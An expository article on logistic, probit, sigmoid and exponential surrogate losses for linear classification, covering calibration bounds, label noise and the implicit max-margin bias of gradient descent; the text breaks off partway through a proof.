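# Logistic, probit and sigmoid losses for classification, and when results proved for the exponential loss apply to them

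## The 0-1 loss, the smooth losses that replace it, and the question of transfer

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. People judge a classifier by how often it is wrong, but training seldom minimises that error rate directly. It usually minimises a loss, a smooth function of the classifier's output that is large on errors and small on confident correct answers. The logistic loss is the most familiar, and the probit and sigmoid losses are alternatives. The exponential loss, used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, is the easiest for theorists to analyse. When many different classifiers fit the training data without error, the loss and the training algorithm together determine which one training produces. Much of the theory about this choice began with the exponential loss, so anyone who trains with another loss has to check whether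 the theorems still hold.

The simplest setting is the linear classifier. Each example is a vector x of d numbers with a label y of +1 or -1. The classifier uses a weight vector w to compute the score w·x, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and -1 otherwise. Learning theorists call this a homogeneous halfspace, because the inputs with a positive score fill one side of a plane through the origin. The margin of an example is its label times its score, z = y(w·x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The 0-1 loss is 1 when z ≤ 0 and 0 when z > 0, so its average over the training set is the training error rate. Data are linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin.

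### Why training does not minimise the error count

Gradient descent, the standard training method, tries to reduce the total loss L on the training set by repeatedly replacing the weights w with w - η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of L and η is a small step size. With the 0-1 loss, a small change in w alters no prediction unless some example lies exactly on the boundary, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists, as He and Little (2023) point out in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*. When the gradient is zero, the update leaves w unchanged.

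Other algorithms do not avoid this difficulty in general. Linear programming quickly finds an error-free classifier when the data are separable, but finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on inseparable data is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset unless P = NP. Even finding an approximate solution is hard. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows that when a conjunction of yes/no features, which is a kind of linear classifier, is right on 99% of the data, it is still NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51%. Always predicting the more common label is already right at least half the time.

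He and Little give an exact algorithm whose running time grows as N^(D+1) for N examples in D dimensions. They report a worst case of 1.2 seconds for 150 examples in three dimensions. For 1,000 examples with 20 features, the same formula gives about 10^63 steps.

The results above are worst-case, but well-behaved inputs help little when the labels can be arbitrary, as *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows. The inputs in that paper follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. If Learning With Errors, a problem from lattice cryptography, has no subexponential-time solution, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best one, for any c > 0. This tolerance shrinks very slowly as d grows, so the result rules out guarantees of even quite modest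 accuracy.

The usual way out is a surrogate loss, a function of the margin that takes the place of the 0-1 loss. If the surrogate is convex in z, the total loss of a linear classifier is convex in w, and every local minimum is a global one. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), add a statistical reason: minimising a well-behaved surrogate has a regularising effect. For some very rich families of classifiers, theorists can bound the future error rate of the surrogate's minimiser although no such bound is possible for the minimiser of the error count. (Whether a low surrogate loss also guarantees few errors is the question of calibration, which comes next.)

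### Four losses

In the formulas below, Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Logarithms are natural.

| Loss | Formula | Shape | At z = -5 | At z = 0 | At z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(-z) | convex, unbounded; grows exponentially on errors | 148.4 | 1 | 0.0067 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(-z)) | convex, unbounded; grows linearly on errors | 5.007 | 0.693 | 0.0067 |
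| Probit | -log Φ(z) | convex, unbounded; grows like z²/2 on errors | 15.06 | 0.693 | 0.0000003 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | not convex; bounded between 0 and 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.0067 |

At z = 5 the exponential, logistic and sigmoid losses agree to four decimal places, while the probit loss is more than 20,000 times smaller. At z = -5 all four losses are far apart. Whether a result transfers from one loss to another depends mostly on how the losses behave when z is large and positive or large and negative.

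The logistic and probit losses both come from statistics. Each is the negative log-likelihood of a model in which the probability of the label +1 rises with the score w·x. That probability is 1/(1 + exp(-w·x)) in logistic regression and Φ(w·x) in probit regression. Standard convex optimisation handles both losses. Both have bounded curvature, and *Distributed Coordinate Descent for Generalized Linear Models with Regularization* (2016) gives 1/4 as the limit for the logistic loss. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, whereas that of the probit loss keeps growing as an example becomes more badly misclassified. The probit loss is therefore smooth but not Lipschitz.

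Papers may write the probit loss differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) defines it as -log(½(1 - erf(u))), where erf is the error function. This equals -log Φ(-√2·u), so u is minus the margin, up to a factor of √2. This factor does not change the limiting direction, but it does change constants in rates and step sizes.

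The sigmoid loss is the closest of the four to the 0-1 loss, with a smooth curve in place of the sharp step. Bartlett and colleagues write it as 1 - tanh(kz), which is exactly twice the formula in the table when k = 1/2. Giving up convexity can help when some labels are wrong. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) trained on a sigmoid loss with adjustable sharpness and let an adversary corrupt a fraction of the labels. They proved that, for Gaussian and some other input distributions, stochastic gradient descent reaches an error rate within a constant factor of the best possible rate, opt, plus an arbitrarily small term. They also constructed a single pattern of label noise on Gaussian inputs, flipping only labels far from the origin, for which minimising any convex decreasing loss gives an error rate of at least order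 opt·√(log(1/opt)). However, their method keeps w at length 1 throughout, while the rest of the theory is about how the weights grow in ordinary training.

### Why the weights grow without limit

All four losses are strictly decreasing in the margin and approach zero without reaching it. If the data are separable and w* separates them, multiplying w* by a factor c > 0 multiplies every margin by c, so the total loss tends to zero as c grows. But the total loss is positive at every finite w, so no finite w minimizes it.

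Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, use a slightly stronger fact. Write ℓ for the loss on one example and take the inner product of the gradient with w*:

w*·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ'(z_n) · y_n(w*·x_n)

Each term is a negative slope times a positive number, so the sum is negative and the gradient is not zero at any finite w. Gradient descent on a smooth loss with a small enough step drives the gradient to zero, which can happen only if the length of w goes to infinity.

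Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the predictions. It therefore makes sense to study the direction w/‖w‖ and to measure its quality by the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin on the training set divided by ‖w‖.

Losses that reach their minimum at a finite margin behave differently. The hinge loss of the support vector machine, max(0, 1 - z), is zero once a margin reaches 1, so training stops at some finite w. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) note in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this w depends on the starting point. The squared loss, (1 - z)² in terms of the margin, is smallest at z = 1 and rises beyond it. If there are more features than examples and the data can be fitted exactly, gradient descent on the squared loss ends at the exact fit nearest to the starting point.

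Separability matters as much as the loss. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) recall the classical criterion that logistic regression has a finite minimiser if and only if the classes overlap, meaning that every nonzero w puts at least one example strictly on the right side and another strictly on the wrong side. The same criterion holds for the probit loss. No finite minimiser exists in the borderline case where some w makes no margin negative but leaves some at exactly zero.

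Data with many features are often separable. If the input vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, separation is certain because the equations w·x_n = y_n have a solution. Fewer features often suffice. Thomas Cover showed in the 1960s that when labels are assigned by coin flips, the threshold is half as many features as examples. In large samples, the data are almost surely separable above this threshold and almost surely not below it. Candès and Sur computed the threshold for Gaussian features when the labels follow a logistic model. It falls to 0.255 features per example when 90% of the labels belong to one class regardless of the features, and it goes to zero as the features become more informative, which makes separation more likely.

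### The direction that gradient descent finds

Among the unit vectors that separate the training data, the maximum-margin direction is the one whose smallest margin is largest. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example. The hard-margin support vector machine finds this direction by minimising ‖w‖² subject to y_n(w·x_n) ≥ 1 for every example. Adding an intercept b by appending a constant 1 to every input changes the objective to ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard support vector machine with an intercept still minimises only ‖w‖².

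On separable data, gradient descent with the exponential loss turns towards the maximum-margin direction from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. Neither the loss nor the algorithm explicitly requires a large margin, so this is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one solution among many that fit the data equally well. The question is whether this result transfers to other losses.

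Two examples in the plane are enough to watch it happen. Put one at (1, 0) with label +1 and the other at (0, -2) with label -1. For weights (w₁, w₂) the margins are w₁ and 2w₂, so any pair of positive weights separates the data. The maximum-margin direction is proportional to (2, 1), with a normalised margin of 0.894. The exponential loss is exp(-w₁) + exp(-2w₂). Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, has an exact solution from a start at zero:

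w₁ = log(1 + t), w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t)

The ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 1/2, and it does, but very slowly. It is 1.16 at time t = 1, 0.65 at t = 100 and still 0.55 at t = 1,000,000. The ratio also tends to 1/2 from a start at (0, 3). With the hinge loss, weights that start there stop at (1, 3), where the normalised margin is only 0.316.

Papers that prove such results for the exponential loss do not always make clear which other losses the results cover. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove their theorems on separable data for the exponential loss. They remark that the results extend to losses with a similar tail, "including logistic and sigmoid losses", but cite the methods of two earlier papers instead of giving a proof. Sometimes extending a result takes more work. One theorem on networks of several linear layers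 covered only the exponential loss, and Nacson and colleagues wrote a new proof to cover the logistic loss, although it has the same tail.

### Two different functions called "sigmoid loss"

Since Gunasekar and colleagues list the logistic loss separately, their "sigmoid" presumably means 1/(1 + exp(z)), the function in the table. In much current machine-learning code, "sigmoid loss" means the logistic loss instead. The usual sigmoid function is σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)), so the table's sigmoid loss is σ(-z), while the logistic loss is -log σ(z) = log(1 + exp(-z)).

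The best-known case of the logistic loss being called a "sigmoid loss" is SigLIP, a Google DeepMind method for training a model to match images with captions. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) treat every image-text pair as a separate binary example, labelled +1 if the two belong together and -1 if not. The last line of their pseudocode computes the negative sum of the log-sigmoid of label times score, which is the logistic loss. *BiCLIP* (2026), a later paper that builds on the method, describes the objective as binary cross-entropy, another name for the same loss.

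The name is also used in code for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. In the TRL library, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* has a default option called "sigmoid". Its documentation gives the formula as minus the log of a sigmoid and describes fitting a logistic regression. The margin is a constant β times the amount by which the preferred answer's gain in log-probability over a reference model exceeds the rejected answer's. PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, in the torchtune library, follows TRL's implementation and has the same default name.

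Evaluating a library's loss function on a single example with z = -10 shows whether it is the logistic or the sigmoid loss. The logistic loss is about 10 there, with a slope close to -1. The sigmoid loss is just under 1, with a slope of about -0.00005, so the example has almost no effect on gradient descent.

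## Choosing a surrogate: when a low loss guarantees few errors

A surrogate loss is useful only if reducing it also reduces the error rate. A convex, decreasing loss does not guarantee this. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to exp(-2z) for negative margins and exp(-z) for positive ones, which is strictly convex and decreasing everywhere. If the label at some input is +1 with probability 0.4, the better prediction is -1, but the score with the smallest expected loss is zero. The score is also zero when the probability is 0.6 and the better prediction is +1, so minimising this loss cannot distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited data.

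### Calibration

To isolate the effect of the loss, suppose that data are unlimited and that the model can choose any score at each input independently of the others. Let p be the probability of the label +1 at a given input, and s the score there. The expected loss at that input is

C(s) = p·ℓ(s) + (1 - p)·ℓ(-s)

The Bayes classifier predicts +1 where p > 1/2 and -1 where p < 1/2, and no classifier has a lower error rate. C*(p) is the lowest value that C(s) can approach over all scores s, and W(p) is the lowest value it can approach over scores that are zero or have the opposite sign to the Bayes prediction. A loss is classification-calibrated if W(p) > C*(p) for every p other than 1/2, which means that zero or wrong-signed scores cannot bring C(s) arbitrarily close to C*(p).

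Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at z = 0 and has a negative slope there. The slope of C at s = 0 is (2p - 1)ℓ'(0). When p > 1/2 this is negative, so C falls as s becomes positive, and because C is convex, no negative s gives a value below C(0). The counterexample above fails because it has a kink at zero, with slope -2 on the left and -1 on the right, so the best score is zero for every p between 1/3 and 2/3.

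The exponential, logistic and probit losses pass, with slopes at zero of -1, -0.5 and about -0.80. The sigmoid loss is not convex, so it needs a separate calculation. It satisfies ℓ(-s) = 1 - ℓ(s), which gives

C(s) = (1 - p) + (2p - 1)ℓ(s)

If p > 1/2, the expected sigmoid loss falls towards 1 - p as the score s grows, and it is at least 1/2 whenever s is zero or negative. The sigmoid loss is therefore calibrated too. But when p differs from 1/2, no finite score minimizes the expected sigmoid loss, even if the labels are noisy. For each of the three convex losses, some finite score minimizes the expected loss whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

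### From excess loss to excess error

Calibration is a yes-or-no property, but Bartlett and colleagues derive a numerical bound from it using a function they call the ψ-transform. Let R be a classifier's error rate and R* the Bayes classifier's error rate. Let R_ℓ be the classifier's expected surrogate loss and R_ℓ* the lowest possible expected surrogate loss. The derivation has four steps.

1. Where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, its chance of error is the larger of p and 1 - p instead of the smaller. The difference is θ = |2p - 1|. The excess error R - R* is therefore the average of θ over all inputs, with zero counted wherever the two classifiers agree.
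2. At an input where they disagree, the expected surrogate loss exceeds its optimum by at least W(p) - C*(p). Exchanging the two labels does not change this amount, so it depends only on θ. Call it ψ(θ).
3. For all four losses, ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. So ψ(R - R*) is at most the average of ψ(θ), again with zero counted wherever the classifiers agree.
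4. That average is at most the total excess loss, because the remaining inputs cannot contribute a negative amount.

The result is

ψ(R - R*) ≤ R_ℓ - R_ℓ*

If the function in step 2 is not convex, ψ is the largest convex function that lies below it. No better bound of this form exists, because for every θ some distribution and classifier have excess error θ and excess loss arbitrarily close to ψ(θ). A loss is calibrated exactly when ψ(θ) > 0 for every θ > 0. With a calibrated loss, the excess error tends to zero whenever the excess loss does, on every distribution.

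### The transform for the four losses

With a convex calibrated loss, zero has the lowest expected loss of all scores that are not on the correct side. So W(p) = ℓ(0), and ψ(θ) = ℓ(0) - C*(p) with p = (1 + θ)/2.

For the exponential loss, setting the derivative of C to zero gives the best score ½ log(p/(1 - p)). The expected loss there is 2√(p(1 - p)), which equals √(1 - θ²), so ψ(θ) = 1 - √(1 - θ²).

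For the logistic loss, the best score is log(p/(1 - p)), and the expected loss there is -p log p - (1 - p) log(1 - p), the entropy of the label. Subtracting this from ℓ(0) = log 2 gives

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 - θ) log(1 - θ)]

The probit loss has exactly the same transform. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2018) provides the concepts that explain why. A proper loss applies to a probability estimate q, and its expected value is smallest when q equals the true probability. A link is an invertible function that converts between probabilities and scores. The logistic and probit losses are both the log loss (negative log-likelihood), which is proper, and they differ only in their links. Either link can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the lowest expected loss is the same. A score of zero means q = 1/2 in both, so ℓ(0) is also the same.

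Reid and Williamson also give a formula for the only probability estimate that fits a given margin loss:

q = ℓ'(-s) / (ℓ'(-s) + ℓ'(s))

The formula gives Φ(s) for the probit loss and 1/(1 + exp(-2s)) for the exponential loss. Scores from training with the exponential loss must therefore be doubled before the usual sigmoid function can convert them to probabilities. For the sigmoid loss the formula gives 1/2 at every score, so the size of a score does not indicate how probable the label is.

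The sigmoid loss has W(p) = 1/2 and C*(p) = (1 - θ)/2, so ψ(θ) = θ/2. Bartlett and colleagues obtain ψ(θ) = θ because their version of the loss is twice as large.

Suppose a classifier's expected loss is within 0.01 of the optimum. For the exponential loss, solving 1 - √(1 - θ²) = 0.01 gives θ = 0.141, so the error rate may be as much as 14 percentage points above the best possible. The bound is also 0.141 for the logistic and probit losses, but 0.02 for the sigmoid loss. To guarantee an excess error of at most one percentage point, the excess loss must fall to about 0.00005 for the three convex losses, but only to 0.005 for the sigmoid loss.

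A simple case nearly attains the logistic bound. Suppose every input has the label +1 with probability 0.57, and the classifier gives every input a tiny negative score. It is wrong 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the best classifier, but its expected logistic loss is about 0.693, close to the lowest possible value of 0.683. The gap is much larger for the sigmoid loss, at 0.50 compared with 0.43.

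The convex losses give a weak guarantee here because they curve at zero. When θ is small, the best score is about θ·|ℓ'(0)|/ℓ''(0), and choosing the wrong side adds about θ²·ℓ'(0)²/(2ℓ''(0)) to the expected loss. This increase equals θ²/2 for all three.

### Reliable labels remove most of the difference

The gap between 0.14 and 0.02 comes from inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. If every input has one label with probability at least 0.9, then θ is at least 0.8 everywhere. The ratio ψ(θ)/θ never falls as θ grows, so the excess loss is at least ψ(0.8)/0.8 times the excess error. If the input determines the label, θ is 1 everywhere, and the excess error is at most the excess loss divided by ψ(1).

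The table gives the resulting bounds on excess error when the excess loss is 0.01.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Any distribution | Likelier label has probability at least 0.9 | Input determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 - √(1 - θ²) | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Logistic | ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 - θ) log(1 - θ)] | 0.141 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| Probit | same as logistic | 0.141 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
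| Sigmoid | θ/2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The four losses have almost the same bound when labels are 90% reliable, but the sigmoid loss has the weakest bound when labels are fully determined. Bartlett and colleagues cover the cases in between with a noise exponent a, which runs from 0 for no assumption to 1 when the label probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2. For the three convex losses, their theorem bounds the excess error by a constant times the excess loss to the power 1/(2 - a). This gives a square-root bound at a = 0 and a linear bound at a = 1, and the person training the classifier does not need to know a.

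The last column follows from the fact that every misclassified example has a loss of at least ℓ(0), so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by ℓ(0). Likewise, if the total logistic loss over a training set is below log 2, every training example is classified correctly.

### Models that cannot represent every function

The results so far assume that the score for each input can be set independently of the others. Linear classifiers don't satisfy this assumption, so minimizing a calibrated loss over them can produce a bad classifier even with unlimited data.

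Suppose each input is a single number x and the classifier has one weight w. Let 90% of the examples lie at x = 1 with label +1, and the other 10% at x = 20 with label -1. Any positive w misclassifies 10% of the examples, and any negative w misclassifies 90%. At w = 0, the average loss has slope ℓ'(0)·(0.9 - 0.1·20) = -1.1·ℓ'(0), which is positive because ℓ'(0) is negative for all three convex losses. Minimising any of them therefore gives a negative w, which is wrong on 90% of the examples. For the logistic loss, the minimiser is about -0.06. The examples at x = 20 dominate the slope because their scores change 20 times as fast with w.

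The sigmoid loss approaches its lowest value, 0.1, as w goes to plus infinity, so a global search would find the better classifier. Gradient descent from w = 0 moves the other way and stops at a local minimum near w = -0.1, where the classifier also gets 90% wrong. The stronger bound applies to classifiers with a small excess loss, but because the sigmoid loss is not convex, there is no general guarantee that training will find one.

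Bounds called H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the set of available models, take such restrictions into account. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, compare a model with the best one in H instead of the best of all functions. Their bounds contain an extra term for each loss, the minimizability gap. This is the lowest expected loss of any single model in H, minus the expected loss if a different model from H could be used at each input. If M_ℓ is the gap for the surrogate and M₀₁ the gap for the 0-1 loss, the bound has the form

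excess error within H + M₀₁ ≤ Γ(excess loss within H + M_ℓ)

If the models in H can produce every real score at each input, as in the one-weight example, Γ is the inverse of ψ for the losses considered here. In that example M₀₁ is 0.1 and the logistic gap is 0.678. The logistic minimiser has zero excess loss within H, but the bound still allows an error rate above 99%, and the actual rate is 90%. For the sigmoid loss the gap is 0.1, so a model whose loss is close to the lowest possible has an error rate of at most about 20%. Mao and colleagues note that perfectly minimising the surrogate within a class such as the linear models does not in general give the fewest errors within that class. The gaps vanish if H contains all functions, or if a single model in H can be optimal at every input.

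Limiting the size of the scores weakens the guarantee further. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) treats linear models whose weights and intercept are bounded. If the intercept is at most B in absolute value, the sigmoid transform shrinks from θ/2 to (θ/2)·tanh(B/2), because an input at the origin can only have scores between -B and B. With B = 1, the bound on the excess error is more than twice as large as it is without the limit.

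Mao and colleagues also prove that the square root is unavoidable for a wide class of losses. They assume that H can produce any real score at each input and that the loss is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero. For small θ, the transform then lies between two positive multiples of θ². The exponential, logistic and probit losses all meet these conditions, so none of them has a linear bound that holds for all distributions. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, and it does have such a bound.

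A smooth, convex loss can still have a linear bound if its curvature vanishes at zero. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, build such a loss from a straight line of slope -1 between z = -1 and z = 1, with a smooth curve at each end. The excess error is then at most the excess loss. If the straight part runs from -τ to τ instead, the bound becomes the excess loss divided by τ. In their calculations with τ = 0.00001, the advantage over the logistic loss disappears. They also report 2.6% better results than cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with corrupted labels. The square root in the logistic loss's bound comes from its positive curvature at the origin, where the curvature reaches its maximum of 1/4. Mohri and Zhong mistakenly attribute the resulting slow rate to vanishing curvature near the origin.

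These results don't show that any one surrogate is best. Reid and Williamson conjecture that for every convex proper loss there is another that leads to fewer errors on some problem with some restricted class of models.

### Label noise

Suppose that an independent coin flip with probability α < 1/2 reverses each training label. Reid and Williamson show that the expected loss on the noisy labels equals the expected value on the clean labels of a modified loss, (1 - α)ℓ(z) + αℓ(-z). If the original loss satisfies the symmetry condition

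ℓ(z) + ℓ(-z) = K

for some constant K, the modified loss simplifies to (1 - 2α)ℓ(z) + αK. The noise then rescales the expected loss and adds a constant, which leaves the ranking of all classifiers unchanged. This holds for any class of models, including linear ones.

The sigmoid loss satisfies the condition ℓ(z) + ℓ(-z) = K with K = 1. For the other three losses, the sum grows without limit as z grows. No useful convex loss can satisfy the condition. If ℓ is convex, then K - ℓ(-z) is concave, and the condition makes the two equal, so ℓ must be a straight line. Since the loss is never negative, that line must be constant.

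If the model can choose every score freely, a calibrated loss still leads to the right predictions even if it is not symmetric. The noise changes p to α + (1 - 2α)p, which lies on the same side of 1/2 as p. The probability estimates do change. With α = 0.1, a label that is certain appears to have a probability of 90%. Reid and Williamson prove that convex proper losses are not robust in this sense, and point out that some non-convex proper losses are not either, so giving up convexity is not enough by itself.

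With a restricted model, the predictions can also fail. Boosting combines many simple classifiers into a weighted sum. Reid and Williamson report that Philip Long and Rocco Servedio constructed a simple task that some weighted sum solves perfectly, but on which boosting with a convex loss reaches only 50% accuracy when there is any amount of random label noise. This happens even with early stopping or a penalty on the size of the weights.

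Four examples in the plane show how this happens. One is at (1, 0), one at (0.02, 0.1) and two at (0.02, -0.02), all with the true label +1. The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly. If each label is reversed with probability 10%, the weights that minimise the expected logistic loss are about (2.45, 9.27). These weights give the two examples at (0.02, -0.02) a score of -0.14, so they misclassify half of the examples relative to the true labels.

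Without noise, the first weight could keep growing until every example had a large positive margin. With 10% noise, the ideal score for each example is only log 9, or about 2.2. The example at (1, 0) keeps the first weight close to 2.2, and a weight of that size adds only about 0.05 to each of the other three scores. Raising the second weight then increases the score at (0.02, 0.1) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each of the other two, so the total loss keeps falling even as those two become misclassified. The sigmoid loss on the same noisy labels is 0.8 times the clean loss plus 0.1, so its lowest values still come from classifiers that are right on all four examples.

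The symmetry result assumes the same label-flip rate for all inputs, unlimited data and a global minimum. Long and Servedio's result describes the worst case, and convex losses often do better on well-behaved inputs. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) lets an adversary choose which labels to corrupt. If the best linear classifier has error rate opt, gradient descent reaches an error rate of order √opt, up to logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small term. This holds when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution or any of a broad family of similar ones.

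The argument starts from the best linear classifier, scaled so that its weights have length V. The logistic loss grows linearly on errors, so the examples this classifier gets wrong contribute about V·opt to the expected loss. Examples within a distance γ of the boundary contribute on the order of γ, and all the others contribute very little once V is a few times 1/γ. The total is about opt/γ + γ, which is smallest when γ = √opt. Gradient descent reaches an expected loss about as low as this classifier's, and a low expected loss implies a low error rate.

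The proof needs a convex, smooth loss with bounded slope, so it covers the logistic loss but not the exponential or probit loss. If opt is 1%, √opt is 10% before constants. The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, which uses a sigmoid loss and weights of fixed length, achieves an error rate that is a constant multiple of opt on similar inputs.

### Where calibration stops

All four losses are calibrated, and the calibration bounds depend only on the expected loss. In the earlier example with two points in the plane, scaling up either (2, 1) or (1, 3) brings all four training losses as close to zero as desired. The calibration bounds don't distinguish between these two directions, although (2, 1) has a much larger normalised margin.

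The direction that gradient descent approaches depends on how the loss behaves at large margins, which the ψ-transform does not determine. For example, the logistic and probit losses have the same ψ-transform but shrink at very different rates as the margin grows.

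## The exponential-loss theorem and what each step of its proof needs

Soudry and colleagues proved the maximum-margin result for a class of losses, of which the exponential loss is the simplest. To decide whether the result covers another loss, we need to know the conditions that define this class and why the proof requires each one.

### The theorem and its rates

To shorten the formulas, we multiply each input by its label, so x_n stands for y_n·x_n and the margin of example n is z_n = w·x_n. Let ŵ be the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, which gives every example a margin of at least 1. The largest possible normalised margin is γ = 1/‖ŵ‖. The support vectors are the examples whose margin under ŵ is exactly 1.

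The theorem of Soudry and colleagues assumes linearly separable data and a positive loss that decreases strictly to zero. The loss must be β-smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the margin. The slope must not tend to zero as the margin goes to minus infinity. Finally, the slope must have a tight exponential tail: for large z and some positive constants a, c, μ₋ and μ₊,

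c(1 - exp(-μ₋z))·exp(-az) ≤ -ℓ'(z) ≤ c(1 + exp(-μ₊z))·exp(-az)

Rescaling the inputs and the step size makes a and c equal to 1. Let σ be the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs. Then gradient descent from any starting point, with any fixed step size η < 2/(βσ²), gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

after t steps. For almost all datasets the residual ρ(t) stays bounded. "Almost all" means with probability one when the inputs come from a distribution with a density. For the remaining datasets ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. Either way ρ(t) becomes negligible next to log t, so w/‖w‖ tends to the maximum-margin direction.

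The exponential loss is not β-smooth, because its second derivative grows without bound as its argument goes to −∞. The theorem still covers it if the step size is small enough relative to the initial loss.

The rates follow from the formula for w(t). Here the margin gap is γ minus the normalised margin of w(t).

| Quantity | Almost all datasets | All separable datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 1/t | 1/t |
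| Margin gap | 1/log t | 1/log t |
| Distance between w/‖w‖ and the maximum-margin direction | 1/log t | log log t/log t |
| 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them | 1/(log t)² | (log log t/log t)² |

After t steps the weights have length about (log t)/γ, so a bounded residual in a different direction changes their direction by an amount of order 1/log t. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) gives the same rate, 1/log t, for the closing of the margin gap under gradient descent.

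The earlier dataset with two examples, now written (1, 0) and (0, 2), shows how different the two rates are. Its exact solution has a loss of about 1.25/t and a margin gap of about 0.25/log t. The gap is 0.018 at t = 10^6 and does not halve until t = 10^12, when the loss is a million times smaller than it was at t = 10^6.

### The one-example case

The logarithm is easiest to see with a single example at (1, 0). Under gradient flow with the exponential loss,

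dw₁/dt = exp(-w₁), dw₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the equation for w₁ by exp(w₁) shows that exp(w₁) grows at a constant rate of 1. From a start at zero, exp(w₁) = 1 + t, so

w₁ = log(1 + t)

and the loss is exactly 1/(1 + t). Each increase in the weight shrinks the gradient by an exponential factor, so the weight is 13.8 at t = 10^6 and still only 27.6 at t = 10^12.

The weight w₂ never changes. If it starts at 1, the direction of w differs from (1, 0) by about 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues use this example to argue that their rates are tight. The argument works for the loss, the direction and the angle, but not for the margin gap, which here is about 1/(2(log t)²). The dataset with two examples shows that the margin rate is also tight, because its gap shrinks like 1/log t.

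### The proof for the exponential loss

The proof is shortest for gradient flow, where

dw/dt = Σ exp(-z_n)·x_n

It begins by showing that every margin goes to infinity. Let u be the maximum-margin direction. Every u·x_n is at least γ, so

-u·∇L = Σ exp(-z_n)(u·x_n) ≥ γL

and therefore ‖∇L‖ ≥ γL. Gradient flow reduces the loss at the rate ‖∇L‖², which gives dL/dt ≤ -γ²L². Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, integrates this inequality to get

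L(t) ≤ 1/(1/L(0) + γ²t)

The loss therefore tends to zero. Each term exp(-z_n) is at most the total loss, so every margin z_n goes to infinity. If every input has norm at most 1, then ‖∇L‖ ≤ L also holds, and the same calculation gives L(t) ≥ 1/(1/L(0) + t), so the loss cannot fall faster than 1/t.

Next, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. Suppose for now that w/‖w‖ converges to some direction v. The gradient is a sum of inputs weighted by exp(-z_n), so an example with margin 10 has about 22,000 times the weight of an example with margin 20. Once w has doubled in length, the margins are 20 and 40 and the ratio is about 485 million. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin under v affect the gradient's direction.

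This determines the direction. The weight vector w(t) is the starting point plus the sum of all the updates so far. Since its length grows without limit, the starting point and the early updates lose their influence, and v must be a non-negative combination of the inputs with the smallest margin. Scale v so that this smallest margin equals 1. The scaled vector v̂ gives every example a margin of at least 1 and satisfies

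v̂ = Σ α_n·x_n, with α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 whenever v̂·x_n > 1

These are the KKT conditions of the support vector machine, the first-order conditions for minimising ‖w‖² subject to margins of at least 1. The problem is convex and has a single solution, so v̂ = ŵ. In the dataset with two examples, ŵ = (1, ½) = 1·(1, 0) + ¼·(0, 2).

So far the argument has assumed that the direction converges. Soudry and colleagues remove this assumption by substituting the expected answer into the equation. They write

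w(t) = ŵ log t + w̃ + r(t)

where w̃ is a fixed vector chosen so that exp(-w̃·x_n) = α_n for every support vector. It remains to show that r stays bounded. A support vector has ŵ·x_n = 1, so its weight in the gradient is (α_n/t)·exp(-r·x_n). If r were zero, the support vectors together would contribute Σ (α_n/t)·x_n = ŵ/t to dw/dt. That is exactly the derivative of ŵ log t, so the leading terms cancel.

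To see what happens when r is not zero, write q_n = r·x_n. After the cancellation,

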